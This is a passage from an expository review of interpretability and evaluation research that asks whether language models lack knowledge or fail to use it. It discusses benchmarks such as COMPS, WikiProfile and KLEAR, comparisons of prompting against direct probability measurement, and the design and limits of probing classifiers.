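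One would expect this if the pictures added knowledge but did not improve the ability to keep two new words apart. The gains are small, though, and a model close to guessing on the distractor items might show no change for other reasons. The experiment also changes what a model starts with, whereas the benchmark TaxonomiGQA is used to compare existing language models with versions trained further on images.

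Researchers also cannot easily use BabyLM models to test Lampinen's objection. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text do not learn reliably from examples in a prompt. They cite research in which the internal mechanisms for this kind of learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated the base facts into 17 languages and tested a larger model from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model easily picked a toaster over a wren as the thing that heats food, but did worse when the alternative was a coffee maker. It also did worse in languages with less training text. *XCOMPS* has no made-up words or distractors, so it tests whether the model has the facts but not whether it can extend them to a new category.

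There appear to be no published COMPS results on inheritance for the large models of 2025 and 2026. The failures described above come from older or very small models, and current models may not share them. GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well on the easier and harder questions in KLEAR. Although KLEAR is a different task, this result makes failure on a two-sentence inference about wugs seem unlikely, at least when the model can write out its reasoning. The COMPS method could test whether the same model would give the right phrase a higher probability without any reasoning.

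### What the answers leave open

Suppose a model reads "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin" and then gives "can fly" a higher probability after "a dax" than after "a wug". Three different errors could produce this same score. The model may have attached the wrong bird to each word. It may have attached the right birds but failed to retrieve that robins fly. Or it may have done both correctly, but the more recent mention of "dax" skewed the final probabilities.

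Right answers are also ambiguous, even after six examples, because a model may rely on similarity rather than taxonomy. Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity separately. In COMPS, similarity and taxonomy often lead to the same answer, because calling a wug a robin also makes the two words similar.

More behavioural tests can check for other shortcuts, as the pattern-breaking items did for position, but only for those the experimenter has thought of. Misra and colleagues describe behavioural testing as correlational at its core, and suggest also studying a model's internal representations and running experiments that change them. Suppose the hidden state at "wug" contained the information that a wug is a robin, and altering that information changed whether the model gave "can fly" the higher probability. The first explanation of the error would then be much less likely.

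## The same knowledge tested in different ways

Researchers can try to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge by testing the same fact twice and changing something else, such as the wording, the answer format or the amount of reasoning needed to apply the fact. If the model succeeds on one version and fails on the other, it seems to have the fact but not to have used it in the version it failed.

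Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions about birds right when it chooses between two options, but only 80 when it has to write the answer. It may know 90 of the facts and fail to use 10 of them when writing. Or it may know only 80 and guess on the other 20, getting half of them right. The comparison therefore works only if both versions require the same knowledge and neither gives the model another way to find the answer.

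### Reading probabilities and asking questions

Hu and Levy compared direct probability measurements with prompts in six models: three versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. There were four tasks, each with one direct measurement and three prompts:

- *Predicting a word.* The model had to predict the last word of 384 simple sentences and 222 passages from news articles too recent for its training text.
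- *Comparing words.* It had to prefer the plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and the same sentence ending in "interview".
- *Judging a sentence.* In 735 pairs, one sentence was grammatical and the other was not, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The prompts showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was good English.
- *Comparing sentences.* The pairs were the same, but the prompts showed both sentences and asked which was better.

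The direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. Prompts that looked less like plain text for the model to continue generally gave results that matched the direct ones less closely.

Some of the gap between direct measurement and prompting arises because the prompt shows only one sentence, not because the model has to answer a question. The direct measurement compares the two sentences in a pair, but a model judging a single sentence needs its own standard for what counts as good English. When the prompts showed both sentences, every model that was above chance improved.

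In a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 picked the better of two sentences about 80% of the time with prompts, but only 60% of the time by direct measurement. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may benefit from having some Chinese text in its input first. So a low score on a direct measurement does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge either.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether auxiliary task demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. They used 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and no instruction training. Two of their tasks, word prediction and grammar, again compared direct measurements with prompts. The gap between the two methods was larger for smaller models in both tasks, although the grammar result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). In two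 of the five model families, the grammar gap barely changed with size because the models stayed close to chance on the prompts.

Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo-7B, at ten points during its training. Its word prediction, measured directly, levelled off early, while its answers to prompts kept improving for longer. An experimenter who used only prompts would have concluded that the model learned to predict these words later than it did.

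### Choosing an answer and writing one

In their other two tasks, Hu and Frank compared choosing from a set of answers with writing an answer. One task used number patterns, and the other used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? Many people say $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. In the choice version, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

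On number patterns, choosing between answers helped small models more than large ones (p = 0.009). The trick questions showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. They also showed that offering a choice can overstate what a model knows. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they had a much stronger preference for odd answers that were neither correct nor tempting, so they were probably not working out the price.

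Guessing could also produce a gap that shrinks as models improve. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, which for an accuracy of *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose a model knows a proportion *k* of the answers. It writes all of those correctly and gets the rest wrong, so its accuracy is *k*. When it chooses between two options, it also guesses half of the rest, so its accuracy is (1 + *k*) / 2. The gap is then

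ln((1 + *k*) / (1 − *k*)) − ln(*k* / (1 − *k*)) = ln((1 + *k*) / *k*).

The gap is 2.40 for a model that knows 10% of the answers and 0.81 for one that knows 80%, a drop of two thirds, even though both models use everything they know. Adding more options makes this effect smaller but does not remove it. Guessing may therefore explain part of the result for number patterns. The grammar result is better evidence that extra demands hide knowledge in small models, because guessing gives 50% with either method.

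Choosing an answer can be harder than writing one when the wrong options are tempting. Hu and Frank cite research in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that the wrong options were unusually tempting.

### A task made from facts the model has

In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) identified which facts each model had and then built a task from those facts alone. They started with about 34,000 encyclopedic facts, such as where Barack Obama went to university. They queried each model with a trained sequence of numbers instead of a worded question, because small models respond more consistently to it, and kept only the facts for which the model's top answer was right.

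In the new search task, the model received an incomplete fact about Obama's university and had to pick the sentence that completed it, "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard". The wrong sentences might put Obama at Stanford or Bill Gates at Harvard. The researchers trained each model to do this on 60% of its own facts and tested it on the other 40%. They also varied the wording of the sentences at random so that the model could not find the answer just by matching words.

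All of the models fell well short of a perfect score, although every test question was about a fact they had already supplied. BERT and RoBERTa had supplied slightly more facts than OPT and GPT-Neo but did slightly worse on the search. The models had 125 million to 13 billion weights, and the tests involved 1,134 training runs. Larger models supplied more of the facts, but the gap between having a fact and using it in the search remained.

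The size of this gap is hard to interpret. A fact counted as known after one right answer, so a model that answered "London" whenever it was unsure of a birthplace would sometimes get credit for a fact it did not have. The model also compared the right sentence with only 12 wrong ones during training but faced several hundred in the test, so some errors may mean only that it had not learned to search well. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the changes to the weights small so that the extra training would not erase facts, but they could not guarantee that it taught the task fully.

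### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues call their set of facts and questions WikiProfile. One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to Wikipedia, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

A model counts as having encoded this fact if it names Paterson in at least one of two tests. Both show it the Wikipedia passage up to that name. In one, the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist. The model counts as knowing the fact if it also answers all four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational.

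The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. The researchers never allow written reasoning, which they call "thinking", in the encoding tests, but they run the other questions both with and without it.

The results place each fact in one of five profiles. The table shows what each profile would mean for Paterson and how common it was in three models.

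| Profile | Names Paterson after the passage | Passes all four questions without reasoning | Passes all four after reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
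| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The share of facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without reasoning was 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. This share is the sum of "recall failure" and "recall with thinking".

Much of this gap comes from requiring the model to pass all four questions. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If the test used only the original direction, asking, for example, who plays bass in a given band, GPT-5's recall failures would fall from about 35% of encoded facts to about 17%.

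Larger models mainly encoded more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, partly because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

Newer models have since replaced these, but a newer model does not always recall more. GPT-5.2 encoded 92.1% of the facts and failed to recall 35.5% without reasoning, both slightly worse than GPT-5.

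### Does completing a passage prove storage?

Calderon and colleagues selected answers that were hard to guess and did not appear earlier in the passage. A model is unlikely to guess a name like Bobby Paterson, so completing the passage correctly is good evidence that it holds the information. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, the leading models still encoded nearly all of the facts.

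For other facts, the evidence is weaker. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and their details may help a model infer a place or a date. The researchers barred written reasoning to prevent this, but a model can make simple inferences without writing them down. They could estimate how often this happens by using passages about events after a model's training ended. Any correct completion would then be an inference or a guess.

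A model may also have memorised the wording of the passage without linking Paterson to the band in a way that lets it answer questions about them. The information would still be in the weights, so it would count as acquired knowledge. But a better prompt might not bring it out, and the model might need further training.

Failing to complete a passage does not prove that a fact is missing, either. For 3.2% of all the facts, GPT-5-mini failed both encoding tests but answered all four questions after reasoning. It may have worked out the answers, or the encoding tests may have missed facts it had stored. The Inside-Out study looks for such facts in a model's internal states.

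### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. They conclude that leading models have trouble with rare facts mainly because the models cannot recall facts they have encoded.

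This is right about where most of the errors arise, but rarity still has a large effect on what a model learns. The encoding rates for rare and popular facts are both so close to 100% that the difference in percentage points has to be small. As a ratio, the difference is large. A rare fact was 11 times as likely as a popular one to be missing from the model, but only 2.4 times as likely to go unrecalled if the model had encoded it.

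A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in reverse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions than on the original ones. When the models could choose from four options, however, nine did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

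The options may have made the reverse questions easier in another way. In the Love and Money example, the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule that option out without knowing anything about Paterson. One example does not show how common this is, but it weakens the inference that a model that recognises an answer has the link in both directions. Wikipedia facts may also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training text. Experiments on inverse search avoid this problem by training models on synthetic text.

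The reverse questions were still harder when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded. They checked this because the encoding tests have the same answers as the original questions, so selecting only encoded facts might have favoured that direction. The result also held when they compared people with people, places with places and so on.

Wording made little difference to overall success. None of the 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and conversational ones showed a statistically significant difference. Wording could still affect which facts a model got right, since a model might fail on different facts in each version and get the same total.

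### Why written reasoning helps recall

Written reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on questions in the original direction, which narrowed the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

This is surprising, because naming a band's bassist does not seem to require any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

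- Reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, so at least one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck.
- The model works out the answer from other facts. It might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
- Reasoning brings up related details, which help the model retrieve the fact itself.

Reasoning made the Gemini and GPT-5 models, which were trained to reason, more consistent. They more often gave the right answer in nearly all of their eight attempts, which more variety alone would not explain. The larger Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only told to reason step by step. They became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently. The gain in consistency may therefore depend on training, although these model families also differ in other ways.

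It is harder to tell retrieval from inference. In models trained to reason, the recovery rate was 40–65% for facts they had encoded and less than 20% for facts they had not. This fits the idea that reasoning helps retrieve stored facts. But inference could produce a similar difference, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Calderon and colleagues accept this but favour retrieval as the simpler explanation, because none of their questions requires several steps.

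### Applying the same rule to harder cases

To build the matched questions in KLEAR, published in November 2026, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 list the rules and facts that each source question depended on. They then told it to write harder questions using only the knowledge on that list. When they left out the list and just told GPT-5.5 to keep the knowledge the same, 20.4% of its questions required extra knowledge, compared with 1.9% with the list.

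One set of questions is about how investigators recover traces of fuel from fire debris. The answer is always "adsorption", which here means catching the fuel vapour on the surface of charcoal.

- The source question describes charcoal hanging above the debris and asks which method this is. The model only needs to match the description to the definition.
- A harder version mentions only "small black carbonaceous granules". The model has to work out that these would catch the vapour.
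- The hardest version adds details that suggest other methods. A hot water bath suggests steam distillation, and a vial of solvent suggests solvent extraction. The model has to decide which rule applies.

Thirty source questions had versions at all three levels. A grading model reviewed the wrong answers of three Korean models, along with their reasoning, and classified each error as getting the facts wrong or misapplying them. Misapplied facts accounted for 37.3% of errors on the source questions, 60.0% on the harder versions and 76.9% on the hardest. The share due to wrong facts fell from 41.8% on the source questions to 14.3% on the hardest versions.

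The number of knowledge failures also fell on the harder questions, though it should have stayed about the same if those questions only added failures of application. The percentages work out to about 28 in 90 answers to the source questions and 13 in 129 answers to the hardest ones. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues chose nearly all their source questions because at least two of the three Korean models had got them wrong, which inflated the number of failures at that level. The longer questions may also have contained more clues that helped the models recall the facts.

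The grader's labels are also only approximate. In an earlier check, the researchers gave two of the Korean models the relevant facts. This corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors labelled as misremembered facts, but also 75.9% and 78.9% of those labelled as misjudging when a rule applies. Many errors in the second group may have come from faulty knowledge, or stating the rule clearly may have made it easier to apply.

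As expected, none of the eight models did better on the hardest versions than on the middle ones. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because with only 30 sets of questions the difference was statistically significant for just one model, A.X K1.

Supplying the facts gives stronger evidence because it can use all 287 questions. On the 78 questions at the middle level, GPT-6.1 Sol made seven errors without help and none with the facts in the prompt. On the 209 hardest questions, its errors fell only from 16 to 12. Claude Sonnet 5.5's errors fell from six to one at the middle level and from 38 to 22 at the hardest. Recent models still fail to apply some facts given in the prompt, though not often. GPT-6.1 Sol may have had an advantage because another OpenAI model wrote the questions.

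The added statements about how the rules relate reduced errors further, but some come close to giving the answer. On the hardest fire question, A.X K1 first chose the headspace method, which analyses the gas above the debris. With the definitions of all four methods in the prompt, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It chose adsorption only after the prompt included a statement that catching the vapour on a material before moving it to a solvent counts as adsorption. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements without seeing the question, but this one describes the case almost exactly.

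Researchers could add a similar case with a different answer to see whether such help improves a model's reasoning or just points to an option. In the fire example, the investigator could leave out the charcoal and analyse the gas directly, which would make the headspace method the correct answer. A model that had learned only to favour adsorption would get this case wrong.

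## How probes read information from hidden states

A probe reads a model's hidden states, so when the model gives a wrong answer about a wug, the probe may be able to show whether the model attached the wrong bird to the new word or made a mistake later. The answer alone can't show this.

### Building a probe for "Is a robin a bird?"

A researcher first needs pairs of words whose relation is known. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The relations included hypernym and hyponym. They added 1,000 unrelated pairs, such as dog and table, and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together".

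The next step is to run the sentences through a language model and record hidden states at a chosen layer and token. The last token is a common choice because, in a model that processes text from left to right, its hidden state can contain information from the whole sentence. Diera and Scherp instead averaged the hidden states of all the tokens and trained a separate probe for each layer.

The usual probe for a yes/no question is a logistic regression. For a hidden state *h*, it computes

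p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *w* · *h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training chooses *w* and *b* to make the following quantity as small as possible over *N* examples, where *y* is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no:

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log p(yes) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − p(yes))] + α‖*w*‖².

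The first part is large when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The second part penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, α. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of probe on the last token of a sentence. Diera and Scherp needed to distinguish five kinds of pair, so they used a version with several possible answers.

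The last step is to test the probe on new pairs. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Diera and Scherp studied, has 4,096 numbers. A probe with that many weights can fit almost any 1,600 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its score on other examples is informative. Diera and Scherp set aside a fifth of their pairs for testing and made sure no word appeared in both the training and test pairs. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised 75% of the hypernym pairs and 84% of the hyponym pairs, compared with 20% for guessing.

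The model may therefore represent which word names the higher category. But the probe may have learned the task from its training pairs, relied on a surface cue, or found information that the model never uses.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. If "dog" got the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts the random tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random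 ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well, but the network with 1,000 hidden units also memorised nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them than the linear probe's 97.2%.

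Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which is often enough to guess its part of speech. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy even when an untrained network replaced ELMo's trained layers.

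*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states contain nothing about the random tags. Hidden states identify words, so a high score on the control task partly reflects the model and not only the probe. Selectivity also addresses memorised words but not other shortcuts, such as word endings, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows that a representation really encodes the property.

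If the test words do not appear in the training pairs, a probe cannot have memorised their random labels, and it scores no better than chance on the control task. Selectivity then gives no information beyond ordinary accuracy. Holding out words is harder when the data are running text. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out that any two sets of sentences share many words, and that the words found in only one set tend to be rare.

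A control can also test for other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from written reasoning will produce a right answer when copied into another run of the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

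### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is for a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by treating probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

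Suppose there are 100 yes/no labels. Alice sends the first 10 at a cost of one bit each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those 10, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits at 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels, the total is

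(size of first batch) × log₂ *K* + Σ −log₂ p(each later label).

If the hidden states represent the property clearly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the rest of the message is short. The message stays long if the probe has to memorise labels one by one. Voita and Titov also use a second method, which includes the probe itself in the message length, and the results of the two methods agree.

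They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). As expected, the message was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On the next layer, the lengths were 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. The message lengths also changed little across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the design.

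A short message still doesn't identify what the probe is reading. If "animal" is nearly always the higher category in a set of pairs, a probe can learn that quickly, and the message will be short.

### Cues in the words

That shortcut is well known from earlier work on classifiers that use fixed word vectors. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains that a classifier trained on dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal may learn only that "animal" is a typical hypernym, and then accept any pair that contains it. Holding out "animal" may not be enough because, according to *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), a classifier may learn a whole region of typical hypernyms, so that training on "device" leads it to accept "appliance". To expose this, the researchers added 139 mismatched pairs, such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon.

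Some probes can't avoid the shortcut. Suppose a linear probe receives one vector for "robin" and another for "bird", each recorded separately. Its score is the sum of a number that depends only on the first word and a number that depends only on the second, so the scores for robin–bird and salmon–fish add up to the same total as those for robin–fish and salmon–bird. If both correct pairs score above zero, at least one wrong pair does too, so the probe can't get all four right.

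In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a probe that multiplies the two vectors together through a table of weights. Their training and test pairs share no words, and the two words in a pair come from different sentences. They also subtract the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors. Perfect classification would score 1 before this subtraction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score for hypernyms after the subtraction was only 0.25. Fixed word vectors from an older system, fastText, scored 0.12.

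The probe did even worse on indirect pairs, such as robin–animal. It had been trained only on direct links, such as robin–bird and bird–animal. Its score averaged 0.15 and fell as the number of links grew.

These low scores seem to conflict with Diera and Scherp's results for the same model, but the two studies used different measures and asked different questions. Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, so the model could work out their relation before the probe read the hidden states. Cao and colleagues did not let the model do this. Their main results also use the last layer, whereas the relation was generally easiest to read in the middle layers. A model could compute that a robin is a bird when given both words, even if it does not store "robin" and "bird" in positions that reveal the relation.

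The direction of the relation was also harder to read than the scores above suggest. Diera and Scherp swapped the words in their test sentences, which should change the label from "hypernym" to "hyponym" and vice versa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs originally labelled hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for those originally labelled hyponyms.

Holding out words from a probe's training data can change the conclusion. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) used a probe to look for hypernymy in BERT. Cao and colleagues report that this probe scored above 90% when only the hypernym was missing from its training data, but below 60% when both words were missing.

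### Holding out structures and testing the text alone

A stricter test of a probe leaves a whole kind of example out of its training data. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from premises. Their arguments had 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. They trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each structure had been left out once. They chose which layer to read using only the training structures, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

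The probe reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a valid conclusion, scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

Villuri and colleagues then tested how much of the probe's performance they could match using the text alone. A measure of word overlap reached 0.759, and a classifier reading vectors from a separate text-encoding network reached 0.642. Among the invalid conclusions, 73 used essentially the same words as the valid ones in a different order, and the probe still reached 0.897 on these. The probe's score was 0.50–0.60 in the first few layers and rose to about 0.95 by layer 16. These results suggest that the probe was reading something the model had computed.

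All the information a probe finds can also be present in the text itself. When models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of those answers matched or beat probes on hidden states.

For the robin question, a researcher could train a classifier on birds, fish and tools and test it on vehicles and musical instruments. The researcher should also try the same classifier on fixed word vectors, as in Cao and colleagues' comparison with fastText. If it does equally well with those, there is no reason to credit the language model's computation for the result.

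### Information that is present but out of reach

In one sense, the words "robin" and "bird" already contain the answer, because anyone with a dictionary can look it up. The standard mathematical measure, mutual information, includes everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. By that measure, processing can never add information about the answer, so a model's later layers can't contain more of it than the original text.

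Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure of information that depends on the reader. In their example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information but adds none in the standard sense.

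To apply the definition, one first chooses a set of permitted readers, such as all logistic regressions. *H*(*Y*) is the lowest average cost, −log₂ p(right answer), that any of these readers can achieve without seeing the hidden state. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest cost when they can see it. Then

usable information = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is yes when they match. The two numbers determine the answer, but a logistic regression can only add them with fixed weights, and neither number alone is informative about the answer. Its best prediction is always 50%, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for yes and −1 for no. A logistic regression can then get every answer right, so the usable information is one bit.

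Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of the total information in a hidden state, while a simple one tests how easily that information can be extracted. Ease of extraction matters more for studying unused knowledge, because a sufficiently powerful probe could perform computations that the model never did. But simple probes can miss information that the model's later layers can extract, since those layers are not limited to computing a sum with fixed weights.

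### Information that the model does not need

Even information that is easy to read may play no part in a model's answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless during training. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, the researchers made tense useless by keeping only the examples, about 70,000, in which both sentences were in the past tense. They trained other networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

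A probe on one type of network identified tense 82.9% of the time when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar when probes identified whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers began with random vectors, the two scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, which were still above chance and almost equal. So the networks kept some information about tense whether or not their task required it.

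An artificial task in which networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, gave the same result. The researchers inserted the letter *c*, which was irrelevant to the answer, at random into half of the strings. A probe still detected whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower for networks with smaller hidden states.

These were small networks of older designs. A large language model may also benefit more from keeping a property that one question doesn't require, since the property could help it predict other text. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer that a model uses a property for a given answer just because a probe can read it.

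According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a main limitation of probes is that they can detect properties the model doesn't use. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't measure what the model does with its hidden states. In some studies, removing a property that probes could read did little harm to a model's predictions. Belinkov adds that a score means little without a baseline or an upper limit, and that it depends on the choice of probe and dataset. Probes can also find only the properties that researchers think to test for. Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, better than absolute claims about a representation's quality.

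### Properties that always occur together

Misra and colleagues give a different reason for testing knowledge with sentences instead of probes. In the property lists behind COMPS, "is an animal", "can breathe" and "can grow" apply to exactly the same concepts. A probe is trained only on hidden states and yes/no labels, so the probes for these properties would have the same training data and end up with the same weights. They would give identical scores even if the model knew that robins breathe but not that they grow.

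The air-sac example has the same problem. If birds are the only animals on the list labelled as having air sacs, a probe for air sacs is a probe for birds. Adding other items can separate some properties. Plants, for example, separate growing from being an animal. But a list of everyday animals may contain nothing that separates having air sacs from being a bird.

COMPS avoids the problem because its sentences name the property, so the model can give "A robin can breathe" and "A robin can grow" different probabilities.

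### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can fail even when a model has the knowledge. The model may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or used too few training examples. A probe can also do worse when the wording differs from its training examples. When Diera and Scherp tested their Llama 3.1 8B probes on new wording, accuracy averaged over all layers fell by 25 percentage points on a new sentence and 17 on bare word pairs. Accuracy at the best layer changed less. They conclude that the information was mostly still there, but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

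A probe reads a model's hidden states, not its weights, so it can miss a fact stored in the weights if the question doesn't lead the model to retrieve it. The model might retrieve that fact when given a different question.

A probe's failure on a fact is more informative when the same probe succeeds on similar facts, or on the same fact worded differently. The failure then suggests that the model handles that case differently, though not necessarily that it lacks the knowledge.

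### The pattern that suggests unused knowledge

If a model has knowledge it doesn't use, a probe of its hidden states should be more accurate than the model's own answers on the same items. Suppose a model wrongly denies 60 true statements such as "A robin is a bird" and wrongly accepts 60 false ones such as "A robin is a fish". Suppose also that a probe trained on other categories classifies 110 of these 120 statements correctly, while a classifier that sees only the text gets about 60 right. The hidden states would then contain information about category membership that the model's answers do not reflect.

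Property inheritance needs a further check, because the probe might make the inference itself. It is trained on examples that label sparrows and eagles as having air sacs, so it can learn to output "yes" for anything the hidden states represent as a bird. A "yes" for robins would then show only that the model had represented the robin as a bird, not that it had combined this with the fact about air sacs. Switching the premise between "All birds are daxable" and "No birds are daxable" prevents this, because the probe can then no longer predict the label just from the robin being a bird.

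If the gap remains, the researcher next compares the probe with the model's own logits, since the right answer may already be visible there. The researcher must then intervene on the hidden states to test whether the model uses the information, both in the task it fails and in one where it succeeds.

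## Knowledge that probes find and answers do not show

The gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's depends on how researchers measure the model's accuracy. Probabilities and logits show how close the model came to writing a different answer, information that the written answer leaves out. A probe may therefore be much more accurate than the model's written answers but only slightly more accurate than predictions based on its logits.

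### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. They take a question with a list of correct and incorrect answers and give each answer a score. K is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

K = (pairs ranked rightly) / (number of correct answers × number of incorrect answers).

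A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

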